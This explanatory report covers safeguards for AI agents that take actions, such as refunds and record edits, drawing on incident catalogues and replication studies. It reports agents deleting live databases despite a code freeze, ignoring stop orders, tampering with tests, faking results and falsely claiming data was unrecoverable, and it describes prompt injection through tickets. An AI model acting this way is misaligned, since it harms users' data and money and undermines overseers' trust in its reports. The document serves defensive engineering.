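# Replacing implicit human safeguards when AI agents take actions in software systems

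## What people supply without being asked when they operate software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses which software tools to call and acts on the results. Companies now use agents for work that employees used to do by hand, such as answering support tickets, correcting customer records and paying refunds. The databases and payment systems involved have some protections of their own, but they have also been protected by the person at the keyboard, who typed slowly, paused over odd requests, remembered what they had just done and had to answer for mistakes. Implicit safeguards are protections like these, which a human operator provides without anyone having designed them. An agent making the same changes provides few of them, so engineers have to build a replacement for each one.

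### From answering to acting

Suppose a clerk at an online shop pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot and asks what to do, and the chatbot recommends a $40 refund. Nothing happens to any account until the clerk has read the recommendation and opened the payment page. If the advice is foolish, the clerk ignores it and loses only the minute spent reading it.

Now suppose the shop connects the model directly to its ticket queue, customer database, payment service and email. When the model requests a refund, the money goes out without anyone reading the request first. The model, now the shop's support agent, edits customer records, issues refunds of about $40 and emails customers, and it can work through all 600 tickets without a clerk.

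Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains that a chatbot answers a question and stops, while an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. In the company's example of an expense claim, its model Claude without tools "can read the receipt but not file it." Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described how the difference affects supervision in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. With a chatbot "the human is in the loop," he said, while an agent can work on a problem for hours or days.

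### The path of one tool call

A tool is an operation that developers make available to the model, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Most tools use an API (application programming interface), the set of requests a service accepts from other programs, just as a web page accepts input from people through buttons and forms. The harness is the software between the model and the API that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, databases and services in which the agent acts.

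A $40 refund takes this route:

1. The harness sends the model the text of the ticket and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it expects.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request along the lines of "issue refund, order 5521, $40". So far this is only text, and no money has moved.
3. The harness reads the tool's name and inputs out of that text and runs the matching code. If the developers have written any checks, they run here.
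4. The code attaches a credential, a secret string that tells the payment service which account is calling and what that account may do.
5. The payment service checks the credential and the form of the request, moves the money and sends back a confirmation or an error.
6. The harness passes that response to the model, which produces another tool call or a closing message.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same round trip and lists refunds for lost orders among the things a developer might let a model do. The credential in step 4 doesn't have to pass through the model either. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* sets out a design for the internet company Cloudflare in which the harness holds the key that makes a credential usable, and the model never receives that key.

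The language model only chooses what to request. Ordinary software handles everything after that, and it can enforce safeguards every time, though by default it enforces few. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cordon* that today's harnesses typically treat each request separately: they check or approve it, run it directly on the underlying system and load the result into the agent's memory. The payment service can check that the credential is valid and that 40 is a number, but it has no way to check whether the customer was owed $40.

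A write action is a tool call that changes something outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund. Looking up an order is a read, which changes nothing in the shop's systems. Reads can also do harm, for instance by exposing a customer's private details to the wrong person, but a mistaken write leaves an error that somebody has to find and repair, such as a wrong address or a missing $40.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to data and services. Before MCP, developers had to write a custom connection for every new data source, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Under MCP, a service publishes its tools through a "server", and any compatible agent can discover and call them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) reports that the number of public servers grew from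 roughly 50 at the launch in November 2024 to more than 10,000 in December 2025. Anthropic has since given the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

MCP specifies how tool calls are sent but mostly leaves tool builders to decide which calls a service should accept. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes this gap as connectivity without governance. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote servers, which found that about 41% exposed tools without authentication, so any caller could use them.

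### One ticket, with and without a clerk

A customer writes to a shop that her parcel was sent to an address she moved out of in the spring and never arrived. She asks for a refund and wants her new address on file. The agent reads the ticket and looks up the order. It then takes three write actions, replacing the address in her customer record, refunding $40 and sending an email to confirm both changes. Each call returns a success message, and the ticket closes within a minute.

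A clerk making the same three changes would also check things along the way. Searching for the customer might bring up two people with the same surname, and the clerk would see that one of them lives in the wrong city. An agent can miss this. Angie Jones of AAIF describes a support agent that should update the address on account 123 but updates account 132 because of a typo in the ticket. The customer database reports success because the request was valid and the agent had permission to make it.

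If the payment page froze, a clerk would remember having clicked and check the order before clicking again. The clerk would also take a request for $4,000 to a supervisor. Neither precaution is in the payment system's manual or built into the software, because a person was always there to take it.

| What the clerk supplies | How it helps on this ticket | What must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow typing | A clerk who has misread the refund policy can apply it wrongly only a few times an hour | A rate limit: a cap in software on how many actions may happen in a period |
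| Remembering a click | The payment page freezes, and the clerk looks before paying again | An idempotency key: a label on the request that lets the service carry it out at most once, however often it arrives |
| A personal login | The system records which clerk made the change and opens only what the clerk's job calls for | An identity of the agent's own, with a narrow scope: the set of operations and records that its credential allows |
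| Hesitation before a large refund | $4,000 instead of $40 prompts a question to a supervisor | An approval gate: a point at which the harness holds an action until a person or an automated reviewer allows it |
| Noticing a wrong name | The name on the account does not match the name on the ticket | Checks in the tool that compare the two and reject a mismatch |
| Being available for questions | A manager can ask next week why the refund went out | An audit trail: a protected record of who or what did which action, under whose authority and with what result |
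| Knowing how to put things right | The clerk restores the old address or phones the payments desk | Ways to undo each change, including compensating actions, which offset an earlier action that nobody can erase |

Slowness, the first row, limits the damage a mistake can do, though it is easy to underrate because it looks like a defect. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each ticket finishes 48 in an eight-hour shift. Wrongly refunding all of them at $40 each would lose the shop $1,920. The agent, making the same mistake across the full queue, would pay out $24,000. Slow work also gives other people time to notice. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that organisations set up their meetings, sign-offs and audits for the pace of human output, and that agents produce work fast enough to overwhelm them.

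The clerk's personal login limits what the clerk can reach and ties each change to somebody a manager can question or discipline. Dykstra argues that no one is responsible for an agent's sign-off unless the organisation deliberately assigns that responsibility. If the shop lends the agent a clerk's login, its records will show the name of a person who never saw the ticket. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) therefore recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a written statement of its purpose and a human owner.

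Hesitation is harder to replace, partly because models have some of it. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with its user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and that it trains for this habit. But a habit that holds most of the time is not reliable enough to safeguard a $4,000 refund. Dykstra adds that people say "I don't know" and hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to read, while models tend to write with the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds. O'Reilly's *We All Built Agents. Nobody Built HR* observes that an employee will often push back on a plan from above that makes no sense, while an agent will usually carry it out across every system it can reach.

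The clerk also watches for deception, a safeguard that has no single row in the table. A customer who wants an undeserved refund from a person has to deceive that person, and companies train their staff to expect it. An agent reads the customer's message as part of the same text that guides its next step, so instructions hidden in a ticket can steer it. A narrow scope, checks in the tool and an approval gate each limit what such a ticket can achieve, but the shop needs all three together.

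Builders can start from the security section of the Model Context Protocol specification, which requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It also recommends that the software on the agent's side ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and keep a log. Together, these measures cover five of the seven rows, at least on paper. The section omits protection against duplicates and ways to undo a change, perhaps because both depend heavily on what the tool does.

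### What chat services and business software already had

Chat systems have safeguards such as logins, usage limits and logs, but these govern conversations. A cap on messages per hour does not cap refunds, since one message can set off dozens of tool calls. A stored transcript may contain the sentence "I have refunded $40", but this doesn't show that the payment service issued the refund. Silverlock therefore calls for the record of an agent's activity to come from the software that carries out and controls its actions, without relying on the model's own account.

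Ticket systems, customer databases and payment services have had their own safeguards, such as permissions and logs, for decades, but most companies set the permissions too broadly. They grant them by role, so everyone in customer support can, say, edit any customer's record. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that although security experts have recommended since the 1970s that each task get the smallest possible permissions, it was impractical to reissue an employee's access for every new task. Companies therefore accepted broad roles and trusted employees to use a small part of their access sensibly.

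*AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly observes that engineers designed today's access systems for humans with stable roles and fairly predictable habits. Wei and Xiong go further, arguing that authorization on the internet "still assumes a human at the end of every session." When a company applies such controls to an agent, they fail quietly, according to Silverlock, "by granting too much, seeing too little, and trusting for too long." Permission to edit any customer record was reasonable for a clerk, but the same permission lets an agent enter the address meant for account 123 in account 132.

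### How good the human safeguard was

People also pay the wrong amounts and open the wrong records. In April 2024 Citigroup employees credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Lake (2025) recounts in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* that two employees missed the error, a third caught it 90 minutes after it posted, and the bank took several hours to reverse it. No money left Citigroup, and the bank maintained that its automatic controls would have stopped any payment. The incident didn't test those controls, but the bank's defence notably relied on them as well as on its staff. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year, according to an internal report.

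Clinicians act as an implicit safeguard when they look at the screen again, see the wrong patient's name and cancel an order they have just placed. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) used the audit logs of a large health system to find orders that were quickly withdrawn. In 2018, clinicians there placed 21.4 million electronic orders for drugs, tests and the like, and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. In 11,537 cases, the same clinician then placed the order again for a different patient, which strongly suggests that the first order had gone into the wrong person's record. Some cancellations will have had innocent reasons, and the method cannot detect errors that nobody noticed.

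Hospital staff place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020). That rate may not carry over to shop clerks, but it gives a sense of scale. At 600 tickets a day, one error in a thousand would put about four changes a week into the wrong customer's record. The same study examined 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors where the record displayed the patient's photograph. It did not assign the groups at random, so something other than the photograph may explain part of the difference. Still, the photograph took clinicians no extra time, and it seems to have helped people who already had every safeguard in the left-hand column of the table.

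## What has gone wrong when agents acted

Most of what outsiders know about agents' mistakes comes from failures that somebody made public. These reports can't be used to calculate how often agents fail. Hospitals can calculate how often their staff choose the wrong patient, because their audit logs also contain the orders that went right. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected public reports of agent failures, checked them against their original sources and rebuilt many of them as experiments. Their system is called ROGUE-AI.

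### Harm without an attacker

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web and found 253 incidents that first came to light between January 2025 and October 2026. For each one, another agent looked for the most detailed source available, such as a company's own post-mortem or the victim's account. These sources confirmed 168 of the 253 records as they stood and 76 more after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven records stayed unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of the two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

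That left 244 verified incidents, of which 199 were eligible for the study. An incident qualified only if the harm came from an action the agent chose, which excluded failures of the vendor's infrastructure and agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. Language models from two companies labelled the cause of each incident, and a third model settled their disagreements. One of the researchers then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label.

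Only 72 of the 199 incidents caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Another 89 were attacks that security researchers demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. Prompt injection accounted for only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was carrying out its task when it ran into an ordinary hazard, such as an amount in the wrong unit or a folder that held the only copy of someone's photographs.

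Data loss was the most common harm in real-world use, with 32 cases, compared with 10 for leaks of private data. The most common cause, in 23 cases, was that the agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount. In one such case, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the live servers of the online course provider DataTalks.Club.

The next most common cause, in 21 cases, was what Wang and colleagues call unchecked authority, in which an agent takes a high-impact action "without the confirmation, limit or scoping a human process would require." Coding agents did this when they published internal screenshots under their users' accounts. The definition covers three of the safeguards that a clerk's job provides and an agent's usually doesn't: the approval gate, the rate limit and the narrow scope. These were probably missing in more than 21 cases, because the labellers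 used this category only when no other cause fitted. For example, an agent that deleted the wrong database counts under "wrong target" even if an approval gate would have prevented the deletion.

For the online shop, writing a new address into account 132 instead of account 123 is a wrong target, and paying $4,000 without asking anyone is unchecked authority. A builder with limited time should therefore start with checks on which record an action will change and limits on what the agent can do alone. The ranking of harms may apply less well to the shop, because coding agents account for 67 of the 199 eligible incidents, payment and trading agents for 10, and customer-facing agents for 5. A support agent that cannot delete a database is more likely to overwrite addresses and pay the wrong people.

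### The deletion of SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. The agent writes and runs software in response to plain-English requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* dates the deletion to 18 July.

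In its own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, SaaStr mentions eleven warnings in capital letters but mainly blames the database setup. Replit gave each app a single database for both experiments and live customer data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. The agent could therefore reach the live records whenever it worked on the app, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

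The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Fortune reported that he recovered it himself, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation described how to undo database changes. Yet the AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, still refers to "permanent data loss". Errors like this help explain why Wang and colleagues had to correct almost a third of their records.

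Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better ways to undo changes, and a mode in which the agent can plan without altering anything. Replit's *Development and production* now explains that changes made during development don't directly modify live data. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases protect live data even if the agent ignores every warning, because it can damage only the development copy.

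### Rebuilding incidents with and without the blamed cause

We can't tell from a news report whether the shared database was to blame. The model might have been careless or misunderstood the task, and each explanation would call for a different repair. Wang and colleagues therefore test the reported cause with a matched control, a second copy of the situation with only that cause removed.

In an experimental version of the Replit incident, a user asks an agent to repair a broken search page. The project is under a code freeze, and its notes mention that the tests and the live site share a database. Setting up the tests recreates the table of executives in that database, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The matched control keeps the same request, freeze and tools, but its tests create their tables in a temporary database.

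The effect of the hazard on a given model is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard present) − P(harm, with the hazard removed)

Running the model several times in each copy gives an estimate of how often it causes harm with and without the hazard. For example, across all replications, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 without it (0.2%), a difference of 17.7 percentage points.

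Several precautions make the comparison fair. After each session, a program checks the files and records for harm, because agents often misreport what they did. Before any real trial, a script that acts recklessly must cause harm in the copy with the hazard and none in the control. The replications must not add any rule, pressure or hint that the original report lacks, because an added hint could push the agent towards the harmful step.

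Agents wiped the live records in about half of the Replit sessions, while the records survived all 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous, but weaker evidence of exactly what happened in July 2025. In SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, and there is no mention of a test suite. The researchers had to work out a plausible way for the task to lead to the deletion.

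The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of the controls. The higher rates can't be applied to ordinary work, because all of those sessions contained a known hazard and most support tickets don't.

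The five models caused harm at least once in 57 of the 108 replications. The study's headline figure of 89% also counts 39 replications in which the researchers reproduced the harm later, after they used older or weaker models, gave the agent more turns, or adjusted the replication to match the report and the product more closely.

| Cause | What the agent did | Incidents in the wild (of 72) | Replications | Sessions with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
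|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient, account or amount | 23 | 10 | 17–21% |
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step that a human process would have held back | 21 | 19 | 29–44% |
| Goal overreach | Left its assigned scope or tampered with tests to reach its goal | 10 | 9 | 21–45% |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 7 | 8 | 0–30% |
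| Untrusted instruction | Followed instructions hidden in a web page, email or ticket | 2 | 43 | 0–28% |

Unchecked authority caused more harm than hidden instructions in all five models. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6-sol, at 43% of sessions compared with 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did harm by following a hidden instruction, but did harm in 29% of the sessions that gave it unchecked authority. Protection against prompt injection alone would not prevent most of the harm from unchecked authority, because there is no hidden instruction to detect.

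The transcripts suggest that the agents lacked the human habit of stopping when something looks wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions from two of the models. In 64 of them, a tool had already returned output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions. A clerk who sees the wrong name on an account may stop without being told to look for it, but these agents carried on unless the software drew attention to the problem. A warning in the tool's output that stated the danger and its consequence reduced harm in all five models.

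### Whether better models will be enough

The ROGUE-AI results give some evidence that these failures will disappear as models improve, but not enough to justify a shop simply waiting.

The situation an agent was in predicted harm far better than the choice of model did. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none of them did in 51. The 2% is low partly because all five models were fairly recent. A wider range would have made the model look more important, since Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer of about $441,000 that none of the five made. The choice of model also mattered a good deal in some individual cases. GPT-5.6-luna didn't wipe the Replit records in any of its 66 sessions, although the five models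 wiped them about half the time on average.

Newer models do better on average. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of its sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. It caused no harm in five replications where at least four of those models had. The comparison leaves out 45 other replications, 30 because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies and 15 because of a setup error. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's own test results, reports a larger improvement on one test of destructive actions, where the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. But in a different test, Mythos Preview still took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time.

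Finished products have safeguards that a bare model lacks, so the researchers also ran ten of the replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, with the approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions. All of the harm came from one replication, in which both products failed every time. In that replication, Apple's iCloud service had moved some files off the computer and left empty placeholders behind. The agents copied the placeholders, ran a check, which the copies passed, and deleted the originals.

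An average of 10% can therefore hide a situation in which an agent always fails. If the shop's customer database has a similar trap, such as an "address" field that holds the billing address, the agent could make the same mistake on every ticket that involves it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was no longer misled by the iCloud placeholders, and models stronger than any in the study, already available when the study appeared in November 2026, will probably repeat fewer of the known mistakes. But the shop can't tell from a model's average score whether its own database contains a trap that the model will miss, and it can prevent some of the damage now by restricting what the agent can change.

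### What two other collections add

The claim that most harm involves no attacker depends on which incidents a researcher includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered consequences, from demonstrated capability, in which someone only showed that harm was possible. The public site, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, applies the same rule, so a researcher's successful attack on a live product counts as demonstrated capability unless it harmed a real party. The distinction matters because vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the records but only 5 cases of realized harm.

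The registry has 81 records in which a generative AI system itself acted and real harm followed. No adversary was involved in 34 of them, or 42%, compared with 86% of the harm in the wild in the ROGUE-AI catalogue. Different rules for which incidents to include probably explain much of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that served a malicious owner and counts reported attack campaigns separately, while the registry includes attacks and misuse alongside accidents. ROGUE-AI is closer to the situation of an honest shop that wants to know how its own agent might go wrong, but the registry still gives the shop good reason to take deceptive customers seriously.

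Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the registry has no independent measure of how consistent the labels are.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what the people affected by an incident could do about it, while the previous two collections sort incidents mainly by what the agent did. It groups 695 incidents from two public repositories into 12 kinds of failure, such as limited visibility, insufficient control and the lack of any effective repair. Because many of the incidents involve chatbots or voice assistants, it also separates cases in which a person took part in each step from those in which the system worked on its own between check-ins.

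One kind of failure closely matches the loss of a clerk's slowness. In 60 incidents somebody could see that things were going wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the system was working on its own. The number is partly a result of the definitions, since a system that runs without its user leaves fewer chances to step in. An agent at the software company PocketOS, for example, deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. But even a person who was watching could be nearly as helpless. A director at Meta saw an agent deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop, but it had removed more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. Wang, Alam and colleagues add that she had told the agent to suggest deletions without making them, and that it lost this instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space.

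Other cases in the collection resemble the shop's work more closely. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. With read-only tools, it would have returned a list of prices. At a financial firm, someone got an agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

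All 12 kinds of failure occurred both with and without close human involvement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less freedom changes how it fails but doesn't eliminate failures, and that an approval step can also fail, for example when a person gets used to clicking "yes". Their sample can't show whether less freedom also makes failures rarer or less damaging, which matters more to a shop.

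### What public reports leave out

Collections of incidents cannot show how often agents fail per action, because news reports don't count all the actions that went well. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. It is at least as likely that companies deployed many more agents and journalists paid closer attention as that agents became more careless. Publication habits also affect the numbers. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten most prolific sources from their main sample, the share of records with realized harm rose from 24% to 40%.

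The reports also contain little information about safeguards. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. The two repositories behind the 695 incidents don't record how many actions an agent took after the last human input, whether it had to pass a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Incident counts can therefore alert builders to problems such as wrong targets and unchecked authority, but they can't show whether approval gates work better than rate limits. Comparing safeguards requires experiments that change one at a time.

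Small errors are the least likely to become public. A deleted database makes news, but a wrong address in one customer's record leads to a complaint at most, and the company has little reason to disclose the error. Some mistakes go unnoticed. The evaluation group METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the group wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically.

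Companies that run agents can do this because they also hold the records of uneventful work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search in which Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. The shop can work on a much smaller scale by dividing the number of refunds and address changes that staff later reverse by the total number the agent made. This gives a rough failure rate, though it misses every error nobody caught.

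## Listing the agent's actions and grading them by possible damage

Before the shop can restrict its support agent, it needs a list of everything the agent can do. That list will be longer than the list of jobs the shop has in mind for it. SaaStr, for example, hadn't realised that its coding agent could reach live records.

### Writing down what is possible

The engineers can start by requesting the list of tools from each connected server. They should use the agent's own credential, because the tools section of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server offer different tools to callers with different permissions. Then they look up what each credential allows, which is often more than the tools use. For example, a tool might only look up orders while the credential behind it also permits deleting them. The extra permission becomes dangerous if the agent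 can also run its own commands on a machine that stores the credential.

Side effects belong on the list too. If closing a ticket automatically sends the customer a survey, an agent that can close tickets can also send email. The engineers should also include any action that expands what the agent can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, starting with those that have no side effects. The ninth class is moving funds, and the twelfth is creating more agents or granting them credentials.

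The list also goes out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five silently. The shop can save a copy of each tool's definition and have software compare it with the current one before the agent starts work.

### Four questions about each action

For each entry, the shop asks whether the action changes anything, who could undo it, how many records one call can touch, and whether it reaches people or money outside the organisation. The answers for the support agent might look like this:

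| Action | Changes anything? | Who can undo it? | Most records in one call | Reaches outside the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No | Nothing to undo | One | No |
| Close tickets | Yes | The agent or a clerk, by reopening them | Every open ticket | Only if closing sends an email |
| Replace an address | Yes | A clerk, if the system kept the old one | One | Yes, once a parcel goes there |
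| Refund an order | Yes | Only the customer, by paying it back | One | Yes, money leaves |
| Email a customer | Yes | Nobody | One | Yes |
| Export the customer list | No | Nobody, once the file has left | All | Yes, if the file leaves |

Exporting the customer list changes nothing in the database, yet it may be the most damaging action in the table.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, distinguishes between restoring data and reversing the consequences of an action. A clerk can restore a customer's old address, but a parcel sent in the meantime will still be on its way to the wrong house. The framework also grades the direct harm of an action separately from the number of people or records it affects. If only records were counted, a $500 transfer and a $500,000 transfer would get the same grade.

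### Read, write and commit

Pan and Hou's system manages work orders for businesses with many stores. They sort its tools into three classes. A read tool has no side effects, so an agent can call it freely. A write tool changes something within the caller's own area. A commit tool has effects that nobody can reverse or that reach beyond the caller's area, such as publishing content to every store. The agent must always preview a commit tool's result first. Of the 85 tools in the production system, 45 are read, 24 are write and 16 are commit.

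At the shop, replacing an address is a write, and issuing a refund or sending an email is a commit. The export would count as a read, so the shop has to grade it separately by how much private data it exposes.

A class belongs to a tool, and the same tool might close one ticket or fifty. Pan and Hou therefore calculate a risk level for each call:

risk level = clamp(base level + sum of adjustments, 0, 3)

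Developers give every tool a base level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). The details of each call then raise or lower that level. Totals below 0 become 0, and totals above 3 become 3. A call at level 2 or above waits for a person's approval, and anything lower runs immediately.

| Condition | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| The call affects more than 10 records | +1 |
| It is a batch of more than 5 items | +1 |
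| There is no way to undo it | +1 |
| It overwrites published content | +1 |
| It reaches into a different brand of the same company | +1 |
| It affects exactly one record | −1 |
| It stays within the caller's own store | −1 |

Suppose the shop gives closing tickets a base level of 1. Closing one ticket scores 1 − 1 = 0 and runs. Closing 12 at once adds one point for affecting more than 10 records and another for being a batch of more than 5, so the call scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and waits. If the shop also applies the reduction for staying within one store, the call scores 2 and still waits.

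The formula has no factor for the amount refunded, so it scores a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund the same. With a base level of 1, a single refund that nobody can undo scores 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and runs. The shop would have to add such a factor, and an extra +1 for any refund above $100 would be enough to hold the $4,000 payment.

Pan and Hou report that the formula raised the risk level needlessly in 23 of 1,247 write and commit calls over four weeks, or 1.84%. In one case, it raised the level for a headquarters manager's query about stock at several brands because nobody had yet given the manager's new role permission to work across brands. The 1.84% figure may overstate the formula's precision, since most calls never triggered an increase. On average, write and commit tools had an increase rate of 18.3%. If that rate held across the 1,247 calls, there were about 228 increases, and about one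 in ten was needless.

Pan and Hou don't report the more important number, which is how many dangerous calls scored too low and ran without approval. A formula that never held a call for approval would produce no needless escalations, so the 23 cases can't show whether this formula is safe.

### Labels that come with the tool

An MCP server can label its tools with annotations. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four of them, each a yes-or-no hint. "Read-only" means the tool changes nothing, and "destructive" means its changes can do more than add something new. "Idempotent" means repeating a call with the same inputs is safe, and "open-world" means the tool deals with outside people or systems. If the tool's author leaves all four blank, a program should assume that the tool makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and deals with outside people or systems.

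A harness could use these labels to run read-only tools without asking the user and to warn the user before running destructive ones. But the tool's author writes the labels and the protocol doesn't check them, so a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. When developers first discussed the idea, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a program could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable." The developers decided to call every annotation a hint, and under the specification, programs are to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

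The shop can therefore rely on labels its own engineers wrote and checked. If a stranger's server labels an action as dangerous, the shop can safely act on that label, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. A "safe" label from a stranger's server is no reason to skip a check.

Even an honest label can mislead, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation for developers counts a tool as non-destructive if it performs "only additive updates". Refunds and emails arguably qualify, since they add a payment or a message and overwrite nothing. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) uses a broader definition of destructive that includes sending messages and moving money. It estimates that about 5% of the destructive tools found by an automatic search of the official MCP registry were labelled read-only or non-destructive and had no step in which a person confirmed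 the call.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from servers in the same registry and found that 26.0% of the tools had none. One publisher, which fills in every field, accounts for 45% of the tools. Without it, the share with no labels rises to 47.2%. The destructive hint has no meaning on a read-only tool, and only 12.9% of all tools carry it where it applies. None of the four hints specifies how to undo an action or how many records the action can affect, so the shop has to answer those two of its four questions itself.

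Most programs also ignore the destructive hint. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source programs and toolkits for running agents handle a tool call under default settings. In 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the program either asked the user about such calls regardless of the label or never asked. An engineer who labels the refund tool correctly may get no protection from the label until someone configures the harness to use it.

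### Asking a model to do the grading

Grading hundreds of tools by hand is slow, and a language model can read their descriptions in minutes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well a model can label tools. Three people labelled 120 tools by what each could do, such as read, delete, send or spend. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the tools itself, using each one's name, description and list of inputs. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions and kept 100 for the test.

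The model agreed with the people on the main action for 90.0% of the unseen tools and on the exact set of labels for 69.0%. The gap matters because a model can correctly label a tool's main action as issuing a refund but miss that the tool also emails the customer. The model and the people agreed 86.9% of the time on whether an action affects other people, money or the physical world. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a model would probably do better on an ordinary collection.

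Yan also simulated a rule that forbids a whole category of action, such as deleting. Because some labels were wrong, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, since most of the model's wrong labels had high confidence. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to the next. Yan concludes that the method is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own."

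Simpler software does worse. A program that matched words such as "delete" in a tool's name or description assigned exactly the right labels to 43.3% of Yan's 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. Yao and colleagues used an automatic search for telltale verbs, labels and descriptions. When they checked it by listing every tool in 40 code repositories, they found that it had missed 83% of the destructive ones.

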